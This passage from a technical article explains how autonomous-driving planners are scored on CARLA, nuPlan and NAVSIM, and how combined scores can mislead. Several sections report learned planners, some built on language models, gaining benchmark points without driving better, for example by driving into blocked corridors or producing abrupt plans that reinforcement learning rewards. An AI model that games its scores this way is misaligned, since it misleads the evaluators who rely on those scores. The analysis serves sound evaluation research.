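Most of the defences above would probably not have helped. Nothing in the published analysis points to a damaged sensor that the car could have given less weight, and a monitor that watches the road ahead would probably not see a person under the car. Planning for several possible scenes could have helped if the car had still considered a frontal impact possible. If the impact had actually been from the side, staying put would only have blocked a lane, whereas moving with a person underneath could kill them. Even if dragging someone is only 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stay put unless the probability that someone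 is underneath is below 1 in 10,000.

Cruise updated its software and issued a recall in November 2023. But a car that stays where it is after every uncertain collision blocks the road until someone moves it. Before the crash, Cruise's cars had already drawn complaints for getting stranded and interfering with emergency vehicles.

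## How stress-test results are combined into scores

A stress test can produce thousands of simulated drives, while a leaderboard usually ranks planners by a single number. To get that number, researchers score each drive and then combine the scores. Choices at both steps can change which planner ranks first.

### Scoring one run in CARLA

CARLA's Driving Score multiplies the percentage of the route that the car completed by a penalty for its infractions. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the formula for one route is

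Driving Score = *R* × *P*, with *P* = 1 / (1 + sum over infraction types of *c* × *n*).

*R* is the percentage completed, *n* is the number of infractions of one type and *c* is the coefficient for that type. Distance the car covers off the road does not count toward the score. The previous version, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, instead multiplied *P* by a fixed factor for each infraction.

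| Infraction | Coefficient *c* (2.1) | *P* after one infraction (2.1) | Factor per infraction (2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The two versions of CARLA's scoring formula nearly agree after one infraction but diverge after several. Under version 2.0, entrants scored below 10 out of 100 on routes of 7 to 10 km. CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because entrants had found that ending a run early could score better than finishing the route. For example, if a planner hits one vehicle in every fifth of the route, its score depends on where it stops.

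| Route completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under 2.0 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 10.4 | 7.8 |
| Score under 2.1 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 19.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 |

Under the old formula, this planner scores highest if it stops after 40% of the route. Under the new one, continuing always raises its score as long as collisions come at a steady rate. Stopping just before a single dangerous spot can still give a higher score. A car that has driven 80% of the route without an infraction scores 80 points if it stops there, but 50 if it continues, hits a pedestrian and finishes the route.

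That 50 also shows that a Driving Score can stay fairly high after a very serious failure.

### Gates and averaged terms in nuPlan

nuPlan's closed-loop score (CLS) treats serious failures differently. Karnchanachari and colleagues divide the measures of driving into gates, which multiply the whole score, and terms that enter a weighted average:

CLS = 100 × (product of four gates) × (5*T* + 5*E* + 4*L* + 2*K*) / 16.

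| Gate | Sets the score to zero | Halves the score |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | Hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or several objects | Hitting one object, such as a cone |
| Drivable area | Leaving it | – |
| Driving direction | More than 6 m into oncoming traffic | Between 2 and 6 m |
| Progress | Less than 20% of the human's | – |

In the average, *T* is 1 if the time to collision never falls below a limit, and 0 otherwise. *E* is the car's progress as a share of the human driver's. *L* starts at 1 and falls as the car exceeds the speed limit by more or for longer. *K* is 1 if the ride stays comfortable, judged by acceleration, turning and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), and 0 otherwise.

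Suppose a car keeps a safe time to collision, makes 80% of the human's progress and speeds slightly, so *L* is 0.95. It also brakes sharply once, so *K* is 0. The average is (5 + 4 + 3.8 + 0)/16 = 0.80. If all the gates are 1, the score is 80. The table shows how one more event would change the score.

| Additional event | CLS |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| The car knocks over one traffic cone | 40 |
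| The car knocks over two traffic cones | 0 |
| The car runs into the vehicle ahead | 0 |
| Another vehicle runs into the back of the car | 80 |

Poor performance on an averaged term can lower the score only by that term's share of the total weight. Poor comfort lowers it by at most 12.5 points, and an unsafe time to collision by at most 31. Failing a gate can reduce the score to zero, however well the car drives in the rest of the run.

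Progress counts toward the average and is also a pass/fail condition, so a small drop in progress can cut the score to 0. A car that made 21% of the human's progress could score 62, while one that drove almost identically but made 19% would score 0. Karnchanachari and colleagues describe their scoring as an initial proposal that they tuned by hand.

### NAVSIM's short version

The PDM Score (PDMS) follows the same pattern for a single 4-second plan. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced it for tests in which the other road users replay a recording:

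PDMS = 100 × *NC* × *DAC* × (5*EP* + 5*TTC* + 2*C*) / 12.

*NC* is the gate for at-fault collisions, and *DAC* is the one for staying in the drivable area. The averaged terms are progress (*EP*), time to collision and comfort. Progress here is relative to the PDM-Closed planner's estimate of how far a car could safely go, whereas in nuPlan it is relative to the human driver.

PDMS gives no weight to driving in the right direction. NAVSIM's second version added this as a gate in the Extended PDM Score (EPDMS), along with a gate for traffic lights. As *SparseDriveV2* (2026) sets it out, the new score also includes lane keeping (*LK*) and a second comfort term (*EC*):

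EPDMS = 100 × *NC* × *DAC* × *DDC* × *TL* × (5*EP* + 5*TTC* + 2*LK* + 2*C* + 2*EC*) / 16.

The second version can also test whether the planner recovers from its own errors. In the two-stage method of *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the planner first produces a plan from the recorded situation. It then plans again from several positions near where the first plan could have ended, using images that the researchers prepared in advance. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the weight of each of these starting positions as proportional to

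exp(−*d*² / (2 × 0.1 m²)),

where *d* is its distance from the actual end of the first plan. Suppose there are two starting positions, 0.2 m and 0.5 m from that point. Their weights are 74% and 26%. If the planner scores 0.9 from the nearer one and crashes from the other, the second stage gives 0.74 × 0.9 = 0.67. The method multiplies this by the first plan's score, so a first score of 0.8 gives 0.53 overall. A planner therefore needs both a good first plan and a good recovery.

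### Combining many runs

The usual way to combine runs is to average their scores. A formula with gates has to be applied to each run before averaging, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) notes for PDMS and CARLA does for the Driving Score. For example, a car that finishes one route with a penalty of 0.5 and drives half of another without infractions gets a Driving Score of 50 on each, so its mean is 50. Multiplying its average route completion (75%) by its average penalty (0.75) would give about 56.

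A mean score can hide a severe weakness. Suppose planner A scores 95 without any disturbance and 90, 88 and 30 under three stresses, while planner B scores 72 undisturbed and 70, 68 and 66 under the same stresses. Planner A ranks higher by mean score, but planner B ranks higher by worst score.

| Rule, applied to the three stressed scores | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 69.3 | 68.0 | A |
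| Worst case | 30 | 66 | B |
| Mean ratio to the undisturbed score | 0.73 | 0.94 | B |
| Pass rate, with a pass mark of 60 | 67% | 100% | B |
| Pass rate, with a pass mark of 80 | 67% | 0% | A |
| Tail average (mean of the two worst) | 59 | 67 | B |

The mean gives all three stresses equal weight, though they are rarely equally important on the road. Suppose the third stress, which A handles badly, affects a share *p* of driving and the rest is undisturbed. A then averages 95 − 65*p* and B averages 72 − 6*p*, so B is better only if *p* exceeds 39%. But if A's score of 30 reflects crashes that injure people, a low frequency does not make it acceptable. The worst-case score avoids this averaging, but it doesn't reflect how common the stress is or the planner's better results.

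The ratio of disturbed to undisturbed performance can make a planner that does poorly even without disturbances look better than it is, as happened with OpenEMMA on corrupted images. The pass rate is easy to understand, but changing the pass mark can reverse the ranking, as the table shows.

The tail average is the mean of a chosen share of the worst results, such as the worst 5%. It is a compromise between the mean and the worst case. In a test of 1,000 runs, the worst 5% would cover 50 runs, so one unlucky run could not determine the result. But the tail average works badly with scores that have gates. If more than 5% of a planner's runs score zero, its worst 5% average zero, so all planners that fail that often get the same result.

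Such conflicts also occur in real results. In *WZPlanner*, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested driving models in CARLA work zones in three kinds of weather. BF++ is a small network they designed for work zones, and SimLingo is a much larger model. The table covers 211 routes and the camera-and-lidar version of BF++.

| Model | Clear | Fog | Storm | Mean Driving Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
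| BF++ | 68.0 | 63.7 | 61.6 | 64.4 | 34.3% |
| SimLingo | 60.1 | 59.8 | 57.9 | 59.3 | 37.4% |

BF++ has the higher mean and the higher score in the worst weather, while SimLingo keeps more of its clear-weather score in a storm (96% against 91%) and has the higher success rate. The routes follow the format of Bench2Drive, where a run succeeds only if the car reaches its destination in time without any traffic violation, according to *DriveDPO* (2025). SimLingo drove slightly more routes without a fault, but it had more collisions (71 against 47) and completed less of the average route (74% against 87%).

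### S-RAF: worst cases, ratios and a mean

S-RAF combines three of these rules. Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues (2024), in *S-RAF*, subject a driving model in CARLA to several types of disturbance, including bad weather, blocked cameras, faulty lidar beams and errors in the satellite positioning. For each type, they run the same route several times, for example in different kinds of weather. They then combine the Driving Scores as follows:

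1. They take the lowest score within each type of disturbance.
2. They divide it by the undisturbed score, which gives one robustness ratio per type.
3. They average the lowest scores from step 1 over all types. This average, the robustness driving score, determines the ranking.

If a model scores 50 without disturbances and 45, 40 and 30 in three kinds of weather, its lowest weather score is 30 and its weather ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. The ratios show which sensor a model depends on, but they are not used in the ranking. The table gives results for three models from past CARLA competitions, with an added column of mean ratios that the framework does not use.

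| Model | Undisturbed score | Robustness driving score | Mean ratio | Average route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 54.4 | 34.5 | 0.64 | 52% |
| NEAT | 19.5 | 12.3 | 0.63 | 33% |
| LBC | 12.5 | 8.3 | 0.66 | 28% |

Ranking by mean ratio would put LBC first, although it completed only 28% of a route on average. Omeiza and colleagues warn against taking its good ratios as a sign of safety. Ranking by the average of the lowest scores puts InterFuser well ahead.

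Averaging over types of disturbance can still hide a failure. NEAT's ratio for camera faults was 0.001, meaning it scored almost nothing with noisy images, but camera faults are only one of the seven types in its average. InterFuser was tested on nine types because it also uses lidar, so the models' averages cover different sets of tests.

The lowest score within a type of disturbance also depends on the number of runs. If scores vary randomly around 60 with a standard deviation of 5, the lowest of three runs will be about 56 on average and the lowest of ten about 52. A type with more variants, and so more runs, will therefore look more harmful even if it is not.

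### Success rate and all-core pass rate

nuPlan-R, the benchmark with learned traffic described earlier, reports two pass rates next to the mean CLS. Peng and colleagues define the success rate as the share of scenarios in which the CLS is above zero. The all-core pass rate is the share in which every core measure, such as safety, comfort and efficiency, scores above 0.5. The run in the worked example above, with its CLS of 80, would count as a success but fail the all-core test, because its comfort term was 0.

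The mean CLS equals the success rate times the mean score of the successful runs. The table shows both parts for nuPlan's hard scenarios.

| Driver | Mean CLS | Success rate | Mean CLS of successful runs | All-core pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 85.9 | 91.5% | 93.8 | 78.7% |
| Diffusion Planner | 75.7 | 84.2% | 89.9 | 64.7% |
| PlanTF | 73.4 | 79.4% | 92.4 | 67.3% |
| PDM-Closed | 67.3 | 80.9% | 83.2 | 46.7% |

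Diffusion Planner has a higher mean score than PlanTF because it fails completely less often, although PlanTF drives better when it does not fail. PDM-Closed avoids complete failure slightly more often than PlanTF, but in about a third of all scenarios it succeeds and still scores 0.5 or less on at least one core measure.

Even the recorded human scored zero in 8.5% of these scenarios, so the worst score and the average of the worst 5% would both be zero for all four.

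### From failures to a crash rate

All these rules describe results on scenarios the tester chose, so a failure rate from a search for crashes, as in the attack tests above, is not the planner's crash rate on the road.

Importance sampling can correct for this in principle. The tester draws scenarios from a test distribution *q* that contains many dangerous ones, and then gives each result a weight based on how common the scenario is in real traffic:

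estimated crash rate = (1/*N*) × sum over runs *i* of *I*ᵢ × *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ).

*N* is the number of runs, and *I*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* ended in a crash and 0 if not. *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability of the scenario *x*ᵢ on the road, and *q*(*x*ᵢ) is its probability in the test. The correction gives a scenario 1/5,000 of the weight if the test makes it 5,000 times as common.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in 1 of 10,000 drives, and a planner crashes in 20% of those drives and in no others. Its true crash rate is 2 per 100,000 drives, so a test of 1,000 random drives would probably contain no crash. If a tester makes half of the 1,000 drives dangerous cut-ins, the planner crashes in 100 of them. The raw crash rate is then 10%, 5,000 times too high. To correct it, the tester weights each crash by the cut-in's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate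 becomes 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002, the true rate. Reaching the same precision would take about 5 million random drives.

The estimate is only as accurate as *p*. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the tester assumed, the true crash rate is twice the estimate.

The test must also cover every way of crashing. Suppose the planner also crashes in 1 of 100,000 ordinary drives, which raises its true crash rate to 3 per 100,000. The 500 ordinary drives in the test will almost certainly contain no such crash, so the estimate will usually stay at 2 per 100,000. About 1 test in 200 will contain one, and because its weight is about 2, it will add 200 per 100,000 to the estimate. The errors average out over many repetitions, but any single estimate can be far off.

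Most of the search methods described earlier cannot use this correction directly, because a search such as STRIVE has no known probability *q* of producing a particular scene.

A model that generates failures at random, such as the diffusion model of Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, comes closer because it could supply *q*. Their ordinary simulations crashed about once in 160,000 runs, so getting even 100 crashes, enough for a standard error of about 10%, would take about 16 million runs. To use the model instead, a tester would have to compute its probability of generating each error sequence, which is slow for diffusion models. The tester would also need some ordinary runs to catch crashes that the model never generates.

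### Uncertainty from repeated runs

Planner A's lead over planner B in the mean was only 1.3 points. Suppose each stressed score came from a single run, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, about as much as in the CARLA test of damaged sensors described earlier. The difference between the two means then has a standard error of

√2 × 6/√3 = 4.9 points,

so the lead means nothing. To make it twice as large as its standard error, the tester would need about 54 runs per stress for each planner. The 36-point gap in the worst case is more than four times its standard error even with single runs.

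This calculation assumes that scores vary smoothly, and gates often break that assumption. Planner A's 30 could be the average of three runs that scored 90, 0 and 0, in which case a single run would score either 90 or 0. It is then better to report how often the planner fails, with a confidence interval. Even after 20 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 14%.

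In Sahu and colleagues' tests, SimLingo's success rate was 3.1 points higher than the other model's. The standard error of that difference would be about 4.7 points if the 211 routes were independent and the two models' results were unrelated. The routes are not independent, because the researchers replayed the same scenarios in three kinds of weather. SimLingo's lead is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

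Testing two planners on the same scenes makes them easier to compare, because a hard scene lowers both scores and its difficulty mostly cancels out of the difference. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared planners this way on NAVSIM. It estimated the uncertainty in the difference with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set at random from the existing one, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference each time.

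Whole recordings were resampled as well as single scenes, because NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes come from only 136 recordings, or about 89 scenes each on average. Scenes from the same recording share a street, weather and traffic, so treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner. The newer version gained 2.9 points on PDMS, and the gain passed their statistical checks. On EPDMS, which adds gates for direction and traffic lights, it gained 0.3 points, and that gain did not pass the checks.

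## What combined scores hide

A planner can beat another on a combined score by far more than chance would explain and still drive worse. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that alter one thing in a scene or plan and measure how the score changes.

### Points for driving into a blockage

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, parked two cars on opposite sides of a road in CARLA and moved them closer together in 12 steps, narrowing the free corridor from 3.64 m to none. They count the four narrowest corridors as blocked, so the right decision there is to stop. Each driving model drove every width three times, so 12 of its runs had a blocked corridor.

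SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 cases and averaged a Driving Score of 52.2. Two other end-to-end models, TF++ and TFv6, stopped every time, as did a rule-based expert that gets its information directly from the simulator. These three averaged lower Driving Scores, between 37.8 and 40.6.

The Driving Score allows this because the extra distance can outweigh the penalty for a collision. Suppose the blockage is 40% of the way along the route. A car that stops in front of it scores 40. A car that pushes through and finishes the route scores 60 if it hits one vehicle, using the factor of 0.6 from CARLA's older formula. If it hits two, it scores 36, less than if it had stopped. BridgeDrive, which also never stopped, averaged 36.1, less than any model that stopped.

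To replace the single number, Bulat and colleagues draw two curves against the width of the corridor. *Commitment* is the probability that the model attempts the passage, and *competence* is the probability that it gets through without contact. Where the outcomes are mixed, they fit an S-shaped curve,

*P*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*x* − *x**))),

in which *x** is the half-way point, the width at which the probability is one half. If every run fails below some width and succeeds above it, they take the middle of the gap between the two widths instead. The table gives the half-way points for the parked cars.

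| Model | Commitment | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m |
| BridgeDrive | Attempts every width | 2.90 m |
| SimLingo | Attempts every width | 3.38 m |

The expert attempts only corridors it can get through, but it also refuses some that the car would fit through. HiP-AD usually attempts corridors between 2.19 and 2.51 m wide and usually scrapes a car in them. Small differences in the table mean little because the estimates are uncertain with only three runs per width. For example, the 95% interval for TFv6's commitment width runs from 2.59 to 3.06 m.

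A half-way point also applies to only one kind of obstacle. Between parked cars, SimLingo needed the widest corridor of any model, but it passed through the narrowest one, 2.44 m, when street barriers and a vending machine formed the sides.

*Decision accuracy* summarises whether a model made the right choice:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable cases passed cleanly + share of blocked cases in which it stopped).

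A model that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. Bulat and colleagues average this score over the parked cars and two tests of a left turn across oncoming traffic, in which the car should wait if the gap between vehicles is too short.

| Model | Driving Score, blocked corridors | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Driving Score, all three tests | Decision accuracy, all three tests |
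|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 37.8 | 12 | 79.8 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 39.1 | 12 | 75.5 | 0.60 |
| PlanT 2.0 (first of three versions) | 44.0 | 3 | 72.6 | 0.56 |
| TF++ | 40.6 | 12 | 59.5 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 39.2 | 11 | 70.4 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 52.2 | 0 | 63.0 | 0.28 |
| BridgeDrive | 36.1 | 0 | 71.8 | 0.26 |

The two measures have the same top three. They differ most on BridgeDrive, which has one of the better Driving Scores but the lowest decision accuracy. Models that stop for parked cars may still not wait for traffic. Of the 29 gaps that required waiting, the expert waited at 13, TFv6 at 6, BridgeDrive at 3 and the other models at none.

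### Which labels rest on convention

Some labels depend on constants that Bulat and colleagues chose, though a closed corridor is impassable whatever constants they choose. They call a corridor blocked if it is narrower than 2.30 m, which is the width of the car's body (1.84 m) plus 0.23 m on each side for the mirrors and a safety margin. One of the four "blocked" corridors was 2.07 m wide, and PlanT 2.0 drove through it three times without contact. Bulat and colleagues exclude such runs from decision accuracy.

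For the left turns, a gap counts as usable if it is at least half a second longer than the car needs to cross from a standstill. If the gap is too short even for a car that is already rolling, the correct choice is to wait. Gaps between these two limits are scored separately.

Changing the half-second margin to anything from 0 to 1 second, or counting the 2.07 m corridor as passable, left the expert first, TFv6 second, and SimLingo and BridgeDrive last. The models in the middle changed places. The expert's lead does depend on which tests are counted. Decision accuracy leaves out a test in which a vending machine stuck out into the lane but always left room to pass, because stopping was never the right answer. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs of that test.

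Decision accuracy can also hide a failure, because it averages how often a robot passes cleanly when the way is passable and how often it stops when the way is blocked. Bulat and colleagues measured it for a warehouse robot before and after extra training. Among gaps between stacks of cartons, the original robot passed 11 of 35 passable ones cleanly and stopped at all 15 blocked ones, which gives ½ × (0.31 + 1) = 0.66. After training, one version passed all 35 and stopped at none of the 15, which gives 0.50. Averaged over three kinds of obstacle, the trained version scored 0.50, up from 0.34 for the original, even though it no longer stopped for anything.

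### Training on the score

Developers increasingly use benchmark scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, or to choose among a planner's candidate trajectories. Zhu and colleagues examined, mostly using NAVSIM's PDMS, whether planners that gain points this way also drive better. A planner can change its driving without changing its score if the score omits the behaviour that changed, if the score depends only on whether a value passes a threshold, or if the simulated controller smooths the change away.

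PDMS gives no weight to driving direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of trajectories in hard NAVSIM scenes. One trajectory in each pair followed the route, and the other ran at the same speed but 1.75 or 3.5 m to the side, in a lane for oncoming traffic. Both avoided at-fault collisions, stayed on the road and made nearly the same progress, and their time-to-collision and comfort scores were identical. The wrong-way trajectories travelled an average of 8.8 m against the traffic, but the average PDMS of the two groups differed by only 0.002 points out of 100. With driving direction as a gate, the difference would have been about 80 points.

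Trained planners drifted slightly in this direction. Reinforcement learning raised the PDMS of the smaller version of ReCogDrive from 86.3 to 90.5, while its score for driving direction fell from 98.0 to 96.7.

Comfort is scored pass or fail, which hides differences between plans that both pass. Only 0.14% of the plans that Zhu and colleagues checked on NAVSIM's standard test failed, so the comfort term barely distinguishes planners. On nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised Plan-R1's score in non-reactive traffic from 85.5 to 88.9, but it also raised the planner's average peak jerk along the road from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³. The comfort term barely changed, and the increase in jerk was probably harmless because the limit is 4.13 m/s³.

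Thresholds matter more when a planner uses the score to pick a plan. DiffusionDrive's newer version generates 800 candidates, and in 274 of 450 hard scenes, several of them tied for the highest PDMS. The tied candidates included both smooth and wobbly paths, so the planner could not use the score to choose the smooth ones.

### When the controller hides a bad plan

NAVSIM scores the motion of a simulated car that follows the plan, and the car's controller smooths out abrupt changes in the plan. Reinforcement learning made Qwen-Drive's plans much more abrupt, raising their average peak acceleration from 0.67 to 1.65 m/s² and their average peak braking from 0.66 to 1.88 m/s². But the simulated car's peak acceleration fell from 0.32 to 0.28 m/s², and its peak braking rose only from 0.41 to 0.53 m/s². Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues removed over two-thirds of the wobble from DiffusionDrive's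 plans, the average PDMS changed by less than 1 point.

Such plans do no harm as long as the car's controller behaves like the one in the benchmark. To test what happens when it doesn't, Zhu and colleagues ran planners in closed loop on 288 difficult scenes, replanning every half second for 4 seconds. In one version a controller followed the plan, and in the other the car moved exactly as planned. The table gives the average PDMS before and after reinforcement learning.

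| Planner | With the controller | Moving exactly as planned |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 58.0 to 79.8 | 68.8 to 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive, large | 62.8 to 78.6 | 69.0 to 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 to 83.4 | 78.7 to 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 to 64.8 | 51.6 to 67.2 |

Training improved three of the four planners when the controller was used but made them much worse without it. When the car moved exactly as planned, with no controller, Qwen-Drive left the road in 26 scenes before training and 111 after. Most of its plans had the car slowing down, but each new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment, by about 2.2 m/s on average. In one scene the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in 4 seconds and left the road.

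No real car moves exactly as planned, so these losses do not predict what would happen on a street. They do show that the gain depends on the planner and its controller together, so a developer who changes the controller has to test again.

NoRD is the counterexample. Training raised its PDMS on the standard test from 73.8 to 84.6, and it still showed a gain in both versions of the closed-loop test. Its plans also became less wobbly, and it kept to its lane and to the right direction more often. It started from a much lower score, so it had more obvious faults to fix. NoRD also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, which may keep its plans from becoming erratic, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

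### Thresholds from other streets

Thresholds also depend on assumptions about where people drive. Karnchanachari and colleagues based nuPlan's thresholds on legal requirements and natural human driving. Canevaro and colleagues applied them to the recorded human drives in their mostly European Shift & Drift scenarios, and the humans scored about 65. With the looser thresholds the benchmark now uses, they score about 90.

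| Limit | nuPlan | Shift & Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Hardest braking | 4.05 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |
| Strongest acceleration | 2.40 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| Distance outside the drivable area | 0.3 m | 3.0 m |
| Distance against the traffic before the score drops to zero | 6 m | 10 m |

Canevaro and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to false safety violations. On crowded streets shared by cars, cyclists and pedestrians, careful drivers pass closer to others and briefly leave their lane to give way. Under the original limits, a planner that copied these drivers perfectly would have lost a third of its points.

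Under the looser limits, a planner could probably drive along a pavement without losing points, provided it hit nobody, because three metres is more than the width of a car. The check also covers only the human drives, so it does not show whether the looser limits change the ranking of the planners.

nuPlan's comfort limits cause a similar problem in Bench2Drive, which uses them in scenarios where the right response is often to brake hard or swerve. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared twenty published methods and found that those with higher comfort scores tended to have lower Driving Scores (*r* = −0.73). The most comfortable method, with a comfort score of 51.5, had a Driving Score of only 30.5. The paper therefore treats comfort as useless for ranking planners on that benchmark.

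Even within one city, a rule that suits one scene can be wrong in another. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected 33,577 two-second stretches of human driving from segments that score badly on the rules behind EPDMS, for example because the driver crossed into the opposite lane to get around roadworks. Human annotators judged about 85% of the stretches reasonable. On a test set of 1,083, EPDMS ranked a reasonable stretch above an unreasonable one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. EPDMS would probably do better on ordinary driving, because the test set comes only from segments that had already scored badly on its rules.

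Sun and colleagues propose letting a vision-language model decide which rules apply in a scene and then computing only those. This raised the 58% to 79%, but they have not tested it in closed loop. NAVSIM's second version has a simpler remedy, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. It ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This also excuses a planner that repeats a human's mistake, and the annotators judged 15% of Sun and colleagues' stretches to be real failures.

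### Why keep a single score

A combined score can still predict better than any of its parts. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of eight models, PDMS had a rank correlation of 0.90 with CARLA's Driving Score, compared with 0.83 for progress alone, 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for at-fault collisions. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth in CARLA, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly.

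*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* reports a correlation of 0.89 between a reduced version of EPDMS and nuPlan's closed-loop score across a larger sample of 83 planners. A fixed formula also prevents researchers from choosing, after the results are in, whichever measure favours their own planner. A planner that must choose among hundreds of candidates also needs some way to rank them.

But the learned planners among those 83 came from two imitation designs, neither of which was trained to raise this score. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about planners like Qwen-Drive, which were trained on a similar score.

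### What to report beside it

A score with gates should be reported with both the share of runs that pass the gates and the average result of those that pass. NoRD's progress score rose by 9 points after training, even though its plans became slightly slower, because the share of plans that passed the gates rose from 82% to 92%. Progress among the plans that passed stayed at 85%.

Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting the measured value next to each pass-or-fail term, such as peak jerk next to the comfort result, and the motion the planner requested next to the motion the car carried out. They also recommend checking whether a gain holds with a different controller. For decisions about whether to go, reports should show the share of clean passes next to the share of correct stops, since the warehouse robot's average rose while its stops disappeared. Scoring the recorded human under the same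 thresholds would have revealed the problem in Shift & Drift.

The older CARLA Driving Score formula can reward stopping early on long routes, so *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports a normalised Driving Score there that removes this incentive. On short routes, it also reports the success rate, which does not depend on how severe a failure was.

Repeated runs also matter because scores can vary even when the setup is identical. Bulat and colleagues ran the same model twice from an identical command, with the same scenario and random seed, and got Driving Scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The two runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulator's physics diverged.

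The full set of tests took about 220 hours on one graphics processor for seven models, with only three runs per setting. More runs near each halfway point would add to that time. Reporting the gate pass rates and the individual terms adds almost no computing time, because the benchmark already computes them before combining them.
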